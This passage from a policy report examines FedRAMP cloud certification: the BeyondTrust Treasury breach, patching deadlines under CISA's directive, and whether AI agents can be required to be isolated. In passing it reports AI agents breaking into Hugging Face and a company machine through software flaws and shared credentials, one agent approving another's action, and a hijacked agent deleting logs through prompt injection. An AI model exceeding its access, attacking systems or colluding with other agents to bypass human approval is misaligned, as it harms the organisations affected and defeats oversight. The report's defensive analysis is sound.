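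GAO acknowledges that eight systems are too few to give a rate for the whole government. Its auditors also marked a practice as incomplete when an agency could not document it, so some agencies may do more than their paperwork proves. Still, the results are consistent with reports covering a longer period. In March 2026, the council of inspectors general drew on 35 reports from 2014 to 2024 and listed continuous monitoring and oversight of providers among the practices agencies most need to get right.

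GSA describes FedRAMP as a source of information for agencies. Weak monitoring undermines that account, because the information protects nobody if agencies do not act on it. In 2025, for example, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China, supervised by "digital escorts", to help maintain its GCC service. The news surprised some former government officials, although Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement in its FedRAMP documents.

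FedRAMP's final 2026 rules, which only recommend that agencies review providers' regular reports, came out the day before GAO published these findings.

### BeyondTrust and the Treasury

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control other people's computers remotely, which makes it a valuable target. In December 2024 intruders used the software to get into the Treasury Department. According to BeyondTrust's account, quoted in The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach an internet-connected system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. There they obtained an infrastructure key, a credential that software uses to identify itself to other software. The key worked in a separate Amazon account that ran the remote-support service, and they used it to reset passwords and enter the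 systems of 17 customers.

In a letter quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the Treasury told Congress that the intruders had remotely accessed some employees' workstations and unclassified documents. The US government attributed the attack to hackers linked to China. People appear to have run this intrusion, but it resembles the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents also used an unknown flaw to get credentials, then used the credentials to reach more machines.

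BeyondTrust held a FedRAMP certification at the moderate level for this product. It ran a certified version for government and a commercial version for everyone else, and it says the attack did not affect the certified one, as GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports. If so, the Treasury offices were using the commercial version, and the case belongs with GAO's findings on uncertified services. The National Law Review took the breach as a sign that meeting government security requirements has its limits, but that reading depends on which version the intruders entered.

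*The US Treasury Attack*, published by BeyondTrust's competitor CyberArk, disputes part of this, saying that the first events in the logs were on FedRAMP assets. Both companies' statements could be true if the intruders touched the certified environment without getting into it, but the public evidence does not settle this. BeyondTrust's account is more detailed and followed an investigation with an outside forensics firm, but the company has an obvious interest in keeping its certified product from being implicated.

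An agency could easily have been using the commercial version, because certifying a product does not move existing customers to the certified copy. BeyondTrust already served more than 200 federal agencies when it announced its certification, and in a sponsored article it urged those on its commercial cloud or their own servers to switch. An agency that checks only whether the product's name appears in the FedRAMP Marketplace could easily miss the difference between the two versions.

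No patching deadline would have stopped the first step, because the flaw was unknown and no fix existed. BeyondTrust also found two flaws in its own products on December 13, more than a week after it first noticed strange activity, and patched them within about a week. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company had not explained what part those two flaws played.

The "Least Privilege" control in the NIST catalog behind Rev5 might have helped more. It applies from the moderate level up and requires a provider to give each user and program only the access it needs. The intruders had used an exposed system in one account to get a key that could reset customers' passwords in another, and the control should prevent that kind of arrangement. However, BeyondTrust might have had a legitimate need for such a key, and its public summary does not explain why the exposed system could reach the key.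 In any case, FedRAMP's rules would have covered only the certified environment and whatever supported it.

Scope is a weaker excuse for the 2023 email theft, because the attackers took the data from GCC, a service that FedRAMP had certified. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest asking separately, after any breach, whether certification covered the system and whether the rules addressed the weakness.

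### The case for the program

Before FedRAMP, agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. A common baseline at least gives every provider the same list to meet. FedRAMP also reduces duplicate reviews, which the House Oversight Committee (2024) praised and Conrad (2023), in *FedRAMP Updates*, summed up as "do once, use many times". The saved effort can improve security if agencies use it for their own settings and monitoring. GAO's findings suggest that many have not, but without FedRAMP they would also have had to do the initial reviews.

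FedRAMP also changes products before agencies use them. Some providers told GAO for its 2024 report that they had to update their infrastructure to qualify. Some had to change their encryption methods, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*. These accounts do not show how much safer the providers became, because a change made to meet a federal standard does not always remove a weakness that an attacker could have used.

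The GCC High reviewers' remark about black boxes is more direct evidence, since it means close questioning had turned up real issues. It also suggests that the benefit depends on having enough skilled reviewers to ask the questions. If so, FedRAMP's loss of staff threatens the program more than any single bad decision does.

A fair judgment of FedRAMP also depends on what agencies would have used instead. The Justice Department saw GCC High as an improvement over old government-run data centers. Nobody has published a comparison, but the argument is reasonable. A flawed cloud service with a large security team may well be safer than a neglected government server, and refusing every doubtful service would have kept some agencies on those servers longer.

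BeyondTrust's account, if accurate, is weak evidence in FedRAMP's favor, because the intruders harmed 17 customers of the commercial version and none of the certified one. The reason might be better controls, or that the company kept the two environments apart. If the certified version had only a few customers, the intruders could also have missed it by chance.

### Why nobody can give a breach rate

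Nobody can tell from public data whether FedRAMP-certified services suffer fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones, which would be the natural test of the program. In 2019 auditors could not tell whether the program was even meeting its own goals. Their report, the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, led to recommendations for a clearer mission and more specific, measurable objectives, as MeriTalk described at the time. In a later review the Inspector General concluded that GSA had made the corrections and needed to do nothing more, but clearer objectives do not show how many breaches the program prevented.

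Calculating a breach rate requires a count of incidents and a count of the services at risk. Certified providers have to report incidents, so the government could count the incidents among them if providers also reported whether each affected system was inside the certified scope. Without that detail, an analyst could either count the BeyondTrust case as a failure of a certified service or leave it out, and the choice would change the result because so few cases are known.

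A comparison group of uncertified providers is harder to assemble, because these providers do not report to FedRAMP and nobody has a full list of the ones that agencies use. OMB could have started such a list by acting on GAO's recommendation to monitor use of the program.

Even complete counts of breaches could mislead. Companies with good security may be more likely to apply, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Other differences would make it look less effective. Government data attracts skilled attackers, and certified providers have to watch for intrusions and report them, so they may record breaches that other companies never notice.

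Serious breaches are also rare enough for chance to hide a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of uncertified services suffer a serious breach each year and that certification cuts the rate to 1%. Among 500 services of each kind, there would be about ten breaches a year in the uncertified group and five in the certified group. Two equally safe groups could easily differ by that much in one year. The difference would take at least three years of complete reporting to stand out, and by then the attackers' tools would have changed.

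Pairs like BeyondTrust's, where a provider runs certified and commercial versions of the same product, offer a better comparison. The company and most of the software are the same, so differences in breaches are more likely to reflect the certified environment itself. Researchers would need dozens of such pairs and, for each one, the number of customers on each version, the sensitivity of their data and the date of certification. They would also need to know what the provider changed to qualify and whether it later made the same change to the commercial version. If it did, both versions would become safer and the comparison would miss the benefit.

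The benefits of certification are also hard to weigh against its cost. FedScoop reported that cost estimates for a certification range from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, because agencies and providers include different expenses and OMB had not told agencies what to track.

FedRAMP could judge the effect of certification sooner by tracking measures that change before breach rates do, such as how long a known flaw stays open, how many machines one stolen credential can reach and how quickly a provider notices an intruder. Class C providers on the 20x route already supply automated results. If FedRAMP collected the same measurements from the commercial versions of providers' services, it could see whether certification changes how providers defend themselves.

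## Can certification rules make providers fix flaws fast enough?

FedRAMP wrote its newest rules to shorten the time that a known flaw stays open. Under the old rules, a provider had about a month to deal with a serious flaw. The new rules, which every certified provider must follow from December 7, 2026, recommend a few days for the most dangerous flaws. However, providers decide for themselves how dangerous each flaw is, and nearly all of the time limits are only recommendations.

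### From monthly scans to limits in days

Most Rev5 providers have scanned their services once a month and sent the results to their customers. RegScale, which sells compliance software, describes providers using spreadsheets and monthly scan packages, with 30 days to address a high-risk flaw. They had longer for less severe flaws, and tracked those they hadn't yet fixed in a document described in FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*. If a serious flaw became public just after a scan, a provider could leave it open for nearly two months without missing a deadline.

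Agencies had separate deadlines for their own systems. CISA's 2021 directive gave them 14 days to fix recent flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and six months to fix older ones, regardless of which machine had the flaw, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA did not penalize agencies that missed the deadlines. Organizations in general fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to finish a fix rose to 43 days. CISA took these figures from a Verizon report, and they are relayed here from Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools.

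FedRAMP took comments on a proposal for continuous vulnerability management from July 15 to August 22, 2025. It then tested the new rules with 20x providers and ran an open trial for Rev5 providers from February to May 2026. It planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027 and to give providers that missed that date until January 2028 to comply.

The White House and CISA overtook that schedule. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems. It also directed the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order contains no patching deadlines and does not mention FedRAMP.

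CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, citing as one reason that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. Agencies must start meeting the directive's deadlines by December 7. On June 16, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date its own rules become mandatory to December 7 as well, because CISA would not accept "slow incremental adoption". A provider that is not ready by then can keep its certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still does not follow the rules.

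FedRAMP has held to these dates. Its public notices through mid-November list no postponement, and its October edits to the rules were mostly cross-references to Rev5 controls. FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026), sent to every provider on July 7, demanded confirmation that they would adopt the rules by December 7. FedRAMP (2026) later reported that 652 services, or 99%, had responded to the test. The ten that had not responded faced revocation.

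Those confirmations are promises, and FedRAMP seems to have had little information about providers' actual progress. FedRAMP's *How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process* advises providers to tell customer agencies about the switch in advance and not to email FedRAMP about it. On November 10, less than four weeks before the deadline, FedRAMP announced that it would use another inbox test to collect information on providers' progress.

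### The directive's four questions

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced the flat deadlines of 2021 with limits that depend on four questions:

- Can untrusted outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Would a successful attacker get total control of the machine, or only partial control?

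CISA publishes its own answers to the last three for every flaw that has an identifier in the public catalog. The agency has to work out the first for itself. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a research center that helps coordinate responses to software flaws, contains all 16 combinations:

| Known exploited? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Limit if partial control | Limit if total control |
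|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

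These are calendar days, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, so weekends count. The limit also changes with the circumstances. If an agency takes an exposed machine off the internet, the limit for an unlisted flaw that offers automated total control rises from 3 days to 60. If CISA then adds the flaw to its list, the limit drops back to 3.

An agency can fix a few flaws quickly because it is allowed to postpone many others. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the method on the flaws at one large civilian agency, about 1% fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. These proportions suggest that the three-day limit is less of a burden than it sounds, though one agency is limited evidence of the workload across the rest of the government.

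The check for intruders matters because a patch does not remove someone who has already got in. *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, published on Inside Privacy by lawyers at Covington, sets out CISA's suggested timetable. An agency should work out whether the strictest limit applies within two hours of a new listing, preserve evidence and apply critical patches within a day, and finish a forensic report within three days. CISA therefore wants the patch in place well before the deadline.

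CISA was already setting short deadlines before December. On Tuesday, October 27, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away to address flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Nobody yet knew how many attacks had succeeded.

The long limits at the bottom of the table work better against an attacker who comes in from the internet and stops at the first machine than against an AI agent that is already inside and looking for its next step. In July, OpenAI's models took over a machine at the company through a published Linux flaw. If a federal agency had the same kind of flaw on an internal machine, and CISA had not listed it, the directive would give the agency at least 60 days to fix it.

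### How FedRAMP sets a limit

The directive binds agencies, so FedRAMP had to turn it into rules for providers. It wrote two sets, one on finding and fixing flaws and one on rating and reporting them. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider makes three judgments about each flaw, taking into account how its own service works.

It first estimates the harm to agencies on a scale from N0 to N5. N0 and N1 mean little or no effect, and N2 means a narrow one. N3 means exploitation could disrupt one agency's use of the service. N4 means a debilitating effect on one agency or a disruptive effect on several, and N5 means a debilitating effect on several. A provider with a single federal customer can therefore never have an N5 flaw, even if an attacker could use it to take everything that customer has.

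The provider also decides whether the flaw is internet-reachable, a term FedRAMP defines more broadly than CISA defines exposure. A flaw in a database with no internet connection still counts as reachable if text that a stranger types into a web form can trigger it. FedRAMP's example is Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that attackers could trigger on machines deep inside a service by sending data that other machines passed along.

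Finally, the provider judges whether anyone could probably exploit the flaw in this particular service. FedRAMP lists factors to consider, such as how easily an attacker could notice the flaw and how it interacts with other known flaws, but declines to recommend a method.

The answers lead to the following limits in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026):

| Impact rating | Class | Likely exploitable and internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
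|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | B | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N5 | C | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N5 | D | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | B | 8 days | 32 days | 64 days |
| N4 | C | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N4 | D | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | B | 32 days | 64 days | 192 days |
| N3 | C | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N3 | D | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | B | 96 days | 160 days | 192 days |
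| N2 | C | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |
| N2 | D | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

Class A has the same limits as Class B. Below N2, the provider fixes what it thinks necessary during routine work.

These timeframes start when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw. FedRAMP recommends finishing the evaluation within seven days of detection at Class B, five at Class C and two at Class D. Detection takes time too, since FedRAMP recommends scanning a representative sample of machines at least once a week at Class B, every three days at Class C and every day at Class D.

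In its June notice, FedRAMP assured providers that they will meet the directive's timelines if they follow its rules. The deadlines for unlisted flaws seem to conflict with that assurance. The directive allows three days for an exposed flaw that gives attackers total control through an automated exploit. A Class B provider that rates the same flaw N5 gets four days after an evaluation that can take a week. FedRAMP says it has confirmed with CISA that its rules meet or exceed the directive's expectations, so CISA presumably accepts a different calculation for cloud services.

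### One flaw and three deadlines

Suppose a Class B provider runs a document-sharing service for several agencies. Its scanner finds a newly published flaw in the page where users upload files. An attacker could use the flaw to disrupt the service for more than one agency, so it is rated N4. Anyone on the internet can reach the page and the provider judges that exploitation is likely, so the provider has 8 days. If it first takes the full week for evaluation, the deadline falls 15 days after detection.

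Now suppose an engineer says that exploitation depends on a feature the provider has switched off, so the provider re-rates the flaw as not likely exploitable. The limit becomes 64 days, or up to 71 from detection. Little is lost if the engineer is right, but if another setting turns the feature back on without anyone noticing, the new rating allows eight more weeks of exposure.

Then CISA adds the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. FedRAMP tells providers to follow the catalog's due dates regardless of how they rated the flaw. Because the page is publicly exposed, the directive gives the provider 3 days, or 14 if attackers can neither automate the attack nor get total control. The provider must also remove the flaw completely, even if it has already blocked every known way of exploiting it.

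None of these limits would stop a fast attacker. Tenable writes that exploitation can begin within hours of a flaw's disclosure, and in Microsoft's fastest examples from the fall, attackers had privileged access less than three hours after their first move. A provider that patches on the third day does far better than the 43-day median, but it is still exposed to fast attackers until then.

A shorter limit still lowers the risk, because attackers do not reach every provider on the first day. Suppose, for illustration, that once the flaw is public there is a 5% chance each day that someone uses it to break into this service. The chance of a break-in is about 96% over 64 days, 34% over 8 days and 14% over 3 days. If AI tools double the daily chance to 10%, the 8-day figure rises to 57%, and the provider would have to fix the flaw in about four days to bring the risk back to 34%. The 96% figure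 applies only if the provider was wrong to call exploitation unlikely. Real attacks also do not arrive at an even rate, and all of these limits help less if more attacks come in the first few hours.

### Firm duties to look, softer duties to fix

FedRAMP providers MUST search for flaws, evaluate them, respond to them "promptly" and report to their customers at least once a month. They MUST also treat a breakdown in their own detection process as a vulnerability. But every time limit in FedRAMP's table is a SHOULD, as is the time limit for evaluation. So is the rule on known exploited vulnerabilities, although FedRAMP described it in its June notice as requiring providers to meet CISA's dates unless they have valid technical reasons not to.

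A Class B provider that takes 20 days to address a flaw it should address in 8 has therefore not automatically broken a rule, but it has to report the flaw as overdue and explain why. The threat of revocation in March applies most clearly to a provider that refuses to adopt the new process. To act against a provider that adopts the process but is habitually slow, FedRAMP would have to argue that its responses were not prompt.

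The mandatory requirements are also weaker for Rev5, which still covers most certified services. A 20x provider MUST check the state of its machines every seven days at Class B and every three days at Class C. A Rev5 provider at Class C or D MUST check only once a month, which is no more often than under the old scanning routine.

FedRAMP is flexible because sometimes no patch exists, or the patch would do more damage than the flaw. It also tells providers that its time limits are maximums and that they should act much faster. In an earlier version of the rules, FedRAMP described a marketplace in which providers compete on security and agencies use the weaker services only for less sensitive work.

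That competition depends on agencies reading the reports. FedRAMP recommends that they review only flaws rated above N2 that are overdue or that the provider has decided to accept, unless the provider suggests that the agency take action or the system is high-risk. In the example above, the re-rated flaw would not become overdue until day 64. An agency that followed the guidance would have no reason to look at it before then, though the provider's monthly report would list it.

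### Providers rate their own flaws

The difference between 8 and 64 days depends on one judgment that the provider makes about itself. If the provider in the example also decides that the flaw could disrupt only one agency, the impact rating drops to N3 and the limit grows to 192 days. A busy engineering team has an obvious reason to choose the ratings that allow more time in doubtful cases, and it can do so without lying.

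FedRAMP responds in part that such ratings are usually correct. It says most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable, because an attack would need circumstances that do not occur in normal operation. This is true of much scanner output, and a rule that treated every finding as urgent would make the real emergencies harder to spot. But FedRAMP's argument is less reassuring when the attacker is an AI agent, which can keep trying until it finds circumstances that a person would never bother to look for.

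FedRAMP partly addresses this by requiring providers to assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw unless the providers have evidence otherwise. A provider can no longer call a flaw unlikely to be exploited just because an attack would take many tedious steps. The CISA directive instead relies on the agency's published answer on whether exploitation can be automated. The law firm Wiley Rein warns in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that this answer may be incomplete or hard to verify.

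This assumption affects deadlines only indirectly, however, because FedRAMP's table has no column for automation. A provider can no longer justify a low rating by claiming that an attack could not be automated, but it can still give other reasons, for example that its firewall or settings make the attack unlikely to work.

FedRAMP also warns that reckless or deliberate misrating will damage a provider's certification. It expects breaches to expose careless providers, because they are more likely to be breached through a flaw they had dismissed. This deterrent has a serious weakness, because the evidence appears only after an attacker has used the flaw. Providers must also report when they found each flaw, how they rated it and how the rating changed, so a reviewer could notice earlier if a provider rates almost no flaws as exploitable.

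*What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary for vendors, summarizes the incentive as "Evidence buys time." The rules should work this way if the evidence is good. A provider that can show why an attack would fail deserves more time to fix the flaw, and it has probably learned something about its own system.

### When a partial fix counts

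FedRAMP distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk from a flaw, from remediation, which removes the flaw. A provider can meet the limits in the table with a partial mitigation that lowers the flaw's impact rating. In the example, the provider has 8 days to get from N4 to N3. The next limits are 32 days to reach N2 and 96 days to reach N1. If each limit runs from a new evaluation, as the reporting rules seem to imply, the flaw could stay in the service for 136 days while the provider meets every limit.

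If a flaw will not be fixed or fully mitigated within 192 days of evaluation, the provider must label it an "accepted" vulnerability and explain why. FedRAMP does not forbid the provider from leaving such a flaw in place.

Allowing mitigation still makes sense when attackers move in hours, because a provider may need days to test a patch but can often filter out the malicious input or switch off the affected feature the same afternoon. FedRAMP recommends this kind of filtering, and once it works, the flaw no longer counts as internet-reachable. The deadline for the N4 flaw at Class B then goes from 8 days to 32. But a filter usually blocks only the forms of an attack that its author thought of. An AI agent can try hundreds of variations with little effort, so a filter that would have held for a month against people may not last as long.

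Known exploited vulnerabilities get stricter treatment. The June notice suggested that a provider could skip the full repair of a flaw once it had mitigated the flaw enough that attackers could no longer automate an attack or reach it from the internet. The final rule, published eight days later, recommends removing a listed flaw by CISA's due date even if the provider has fully mitigated it.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

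A deadline cannot start until someone knows about the flaw, so neither table's deadlines would have applied to the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used in July. Wiley Rein points out that CISA's directive similarly does not address flaws that attackers use before CISA has listed them, or flaws that have no patch.

FedRAMP's rules do more to address the second gap. If a provider cannot remove or fully mitigate a flaw, it SHOULD reduce the risk step by step, even if no patch exists. Older FedRAMP guidance concentrated on flaws in the public catalog, but a provider now has to look for weaknesses of every kind, using methods such as penetration tests and rewards for outside researchers who report bugs. A provider that searches its own code this way will find some flaws before an attacker does.

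For the rest, FedRAMP recommends designing services so that a flaw does less harm. It gives no number or test for this, so providers could follow the advice in very different ways. Protection against an unknown flaw therefore has to come mainly from limits on what an intruder can reach, and a patching rule does not set those limits.

### Can providers work this fast?

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman criticized vendors that claim to lack the resources to deal with a known, exploitable, internet-facing flaw within days. "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," he said, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). He added that such companies should not be selling software to anyone. He blamed slow responses on firms that keep their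 compliance staff apart from the engineers who build the product, but he announced no new enforcement.

Wiley Rein called CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that a three-day limit assumes a patch already exists. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, said that determining which limit applies takes work. *FedRAMP NTC-0014* (Rojas, 2026) collects objections to FedRAMP's version of the rules: providers had less than six months to rebuild their monitoring and reporting, the cost falls hardest on small companies, agencies may receive more automated warnings than they can use, and providers may buy a new dashboard and change nothing else. Rojas supports the general direction of the change, though she works for Coalfire, which advises companies on FedRAMP and so benefits when the rules are demanding.

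Waterman and these critics are partly talking about different things. He was defending fast action on a small group of flaws, and if CISA's 1% figure is typical, that group is small enough for most competent companies to handle. The critics are more worried about the system needed to identify those flaws. A provider has to evaluate all of its flaws quickly and keep an accurate picture of what is reachable from the internet, and a company that has relied on monthly scans may need to build most of that from scratch. But FedRAMP published the basic idea in July 2025, so the companies with the least time are mostly those that waited for a deadline.

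Patching too quickly can break a service. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The update was not a patch for a vulnerability, but it showed what can happen when an untested change reaches every machine at once. A cloud provider that breaks its service with a hurried patch can disrupt agencies as much as an attacker might have. It can lower the risk by trying the patch on a few machines first, which takes time, or by mitigating the flaw while it tests. FedRAMP's rules allow both. CISA expects agencies to install patches by default, but it invites them to get in touch if a particular one causes "severe difficulty".

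AI might make all of this easier if it speeds up repair as much as attack, but the best evidence so far is discouraging. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Microsoft and other organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026), a ProPublica article, describes a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May. In April alone, the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, and it found even more in the first half of May. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

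This example covers only Microsoft's first weeks with a new tool, and Microsoft's code is old and complicated. Its backlog may have shrunk since. Microsoft also found the bugs before any known attacker did, so the search probably made its customers safer even while repairs lagged. But for each bug, someone still has to write a fix that does not break anything else, test it and install it, so a model that speeds up only the search makes the queue of unfixed bugs longer.

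FedRAMP's rules can make a careful provider look bad, because each flaw it finds sets a new deadline. A provider that uses a powerful AI model to search its own code could report hundreds of open flaws, dozens of them overdue, while a competitor that searches less reports almost none. FedRAMP lets providers group related flaws and handle them together, which helps a little. An agency comparing two services would also have to ask how thoroughly each provider had searched, but FedRAMP only recommends that providers include an overview of their testing in the reports.

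## Can certification require AI agents to be isolated?

Agent isolation means restricting what an AI agent can reach and do, which limits the damage if it is hijacked or misbehaves. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a message, a technique called prompt injection. It works because language models do not reliably distinguish text they should read from instructions they should follow. CyberScoop reports that some companies admit they may never solve the problem. A provider therefore has to assume that its agents will sometimes be fooled, and decide in advance how much a fooled agent can do.

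FedRAMP could require most of this now. Its security indicators already limit accounts and network traffic in ways that also restrict agents, but they never mention agents or require a person to approve anything an agent does.

### What each limit prevents

The most detailed official advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, including CISA and the US National Security Agency. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, backed by cryptographic keys that no other agent uses. A provider can then shut down one agent without stopping the rest, and someone who steals an agent's keys gets only that agent's access. OpenAI's test runs lacked this protection because they shared a credential.

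Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do once it is hijacked. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad rights to change files. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the employee had no right to delete them. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". The trick would have failed if the agent had been able to change only the folders where programs are installed.

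The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. Even a one-day credential would last longer than the fastest attacks of the fall. Expiry also doesn't stop a hijacked agent that is still running, because it can request a new credential, so the agencies want the system to check permissions at every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and its permissions aren't checked again, so an attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can use account functions that should have required a new check.

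Restricting an agent's network access makes it harder for the agent to send files to a stranger's server or download attack tools. The restriction is only as strong as the systems the agent can still reach, as OpenAI found with its package server.

A cloud service usually runs many customers' work on the same machines. Separation between customers keeps one customer's hijacked agent away from other customers' data. This kind of separation held at the cloud platform Modal in July.

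The agencies want a human to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The approval also has to come from outside the group of agents, unlike the "GO" that one of OpenAI's agents accepted from another.

This last protection can fail if an agent asks for approval so often that its user gets used to saying yes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, compares this to the login prompts that attackers send to a victim's phone over and over until the victim taps "approve". Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and two of them are hard to undo. A clerk who has to approve all 200 will soon stop reading the requests, but may well read them if asked about only those two.

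### What FedRAMP already asks for

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) apply to the 20x route. Nine of them bear on isolation:

| Indicator | What the provider must show | What it leaves open for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring Least Privilege (IAM-ELP) | "each user or device can only access the resources they need" | An agent is arguably neither a user nor a device |
| Authorizing Just-in-Time (IAM-JIT) | All accounts and services, human or not, get the least access they need, at the time they need it | Whether "need" refers to the current task or to anything the agent might ever do |
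| Securing Non-User Authentication (IAM-SNU) | Non-human accounts and services prove their identity by "appropriately secure" methods | Whether several agents may share an account |
| Responding to Suspicious Activity (IAM-SUS) | The provider disables or secures privileged accounts after suspicious activity | Agents that have only ordinary access |
| Automating Secret Management (SVC-ASM) | Software protects keys and other secrets and replaces them regularly | How soon a key must expire |
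| Defining Functionality and Privileges (CNA-DFP) | Strict definitions of what infrastructure and services can do | How narrow the definition for an agent must be |
| Minimizing Attack Surface (CNA-MAT) | An intruder on one machine has as little chance as possible of moving to others | Agents that have legitimate access to many systems |
| Restricting Network Traffic (CNA-RNT) | Machines limit traffic in and out | Stolen data that leaves through a permitted channel, such as email |
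| Using Logical Networking (CNA-ULN) | Network software controls which traffic can flow where | Whether it separates agents or customers from each other |

IAM-JIT is the most useful of these, because an assessor can reasonably count an agent as a non-human account or service. It helps less when the agent works through an employee's account. The employee may need all of the account's access, so the account passes even though the agent needs only a fraction of that access. NIST's specialists say that giving agents a person's credentials has quickly become common.

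A provider's automated checks on these indicators don't have to cover AI agents, either. A provider could get excellent results for its employees and database servers without examining its newest product, an agent with access to every customer's inbox.

The Rev5 controls are more detailed but no more specific about agents, since the SP 800-53 catalog they come from dates from 2020. The least-privilege control, AC-06, does cover both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. IA-02 requires a provider to identify each user and link that identity to the processes acting for the user. This lets the provider trace an agent's actions to its user, but it does not give the agent its own identity. Three other controls come close to isolation in the everyday sense. SC-04 forbids unintended transfers of information through shared resources, which is the nearest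 the catalog comes to separating cloud customers. SC-39 requires running programs to be kept in separate areas of a machine, and SC-07 (21) requires chosen parts of a system to be isolated from the rest.

FedRAMP lists related controls under each indicator, but the lists omit two that would suit agents. IA-09 requires services and applications to identify themselves individually before they communicate. AC-03 (02), "Dual Authorization", requires two people to approve chosen actions. A rule for agents would probably need only one approver, but dual authorization is a precedent, older than AI agents, for requiring a person to approve a dangerous command before it runs. FedRAMP could add both controls to its lists without waiting for a new standard.

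FedRAMP has shown no sign of planning to require that AI agents be isolated. FedRAMP (2026) lists its notices and requests for comment, and no title through mid-November concerns AI agents. It has dealt with AI mostly as something agencies want to buy, and in August 2025 it published criteria for prioritizing AI services. FedRAMP could add an isolation rule to Class D of its 20x route, whose requirements it is still developing. But it expects few commercial services to invest in that class, so a rule limited to Class D would miss most of the products agencies use.

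### What the standards bodies have finished

NIST has three projects on agent security, and none of them has yet produced a requirement that an assessor could apply.

NIST's planned control overlays would fit FedRAMP best. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalog to one kind of technology by selecting controls, modifying them and setting values such as how often to do something, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. Rev5 providers already work from that catalog, so FedRAMP could adopt an overlay for agents with little rework. NIST published the concept in August 2025 and proposed five use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) offered an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, but no draft for agents. The title follows a September executive order that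 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST, the overlays will be voluntary, so they would bind providers only if FedRAMP or OMB made them mandatory.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a broader effort in February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the center promised to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity, and said guidelines would follow. The initiative is a program of work and contains nothing an assessor could check.

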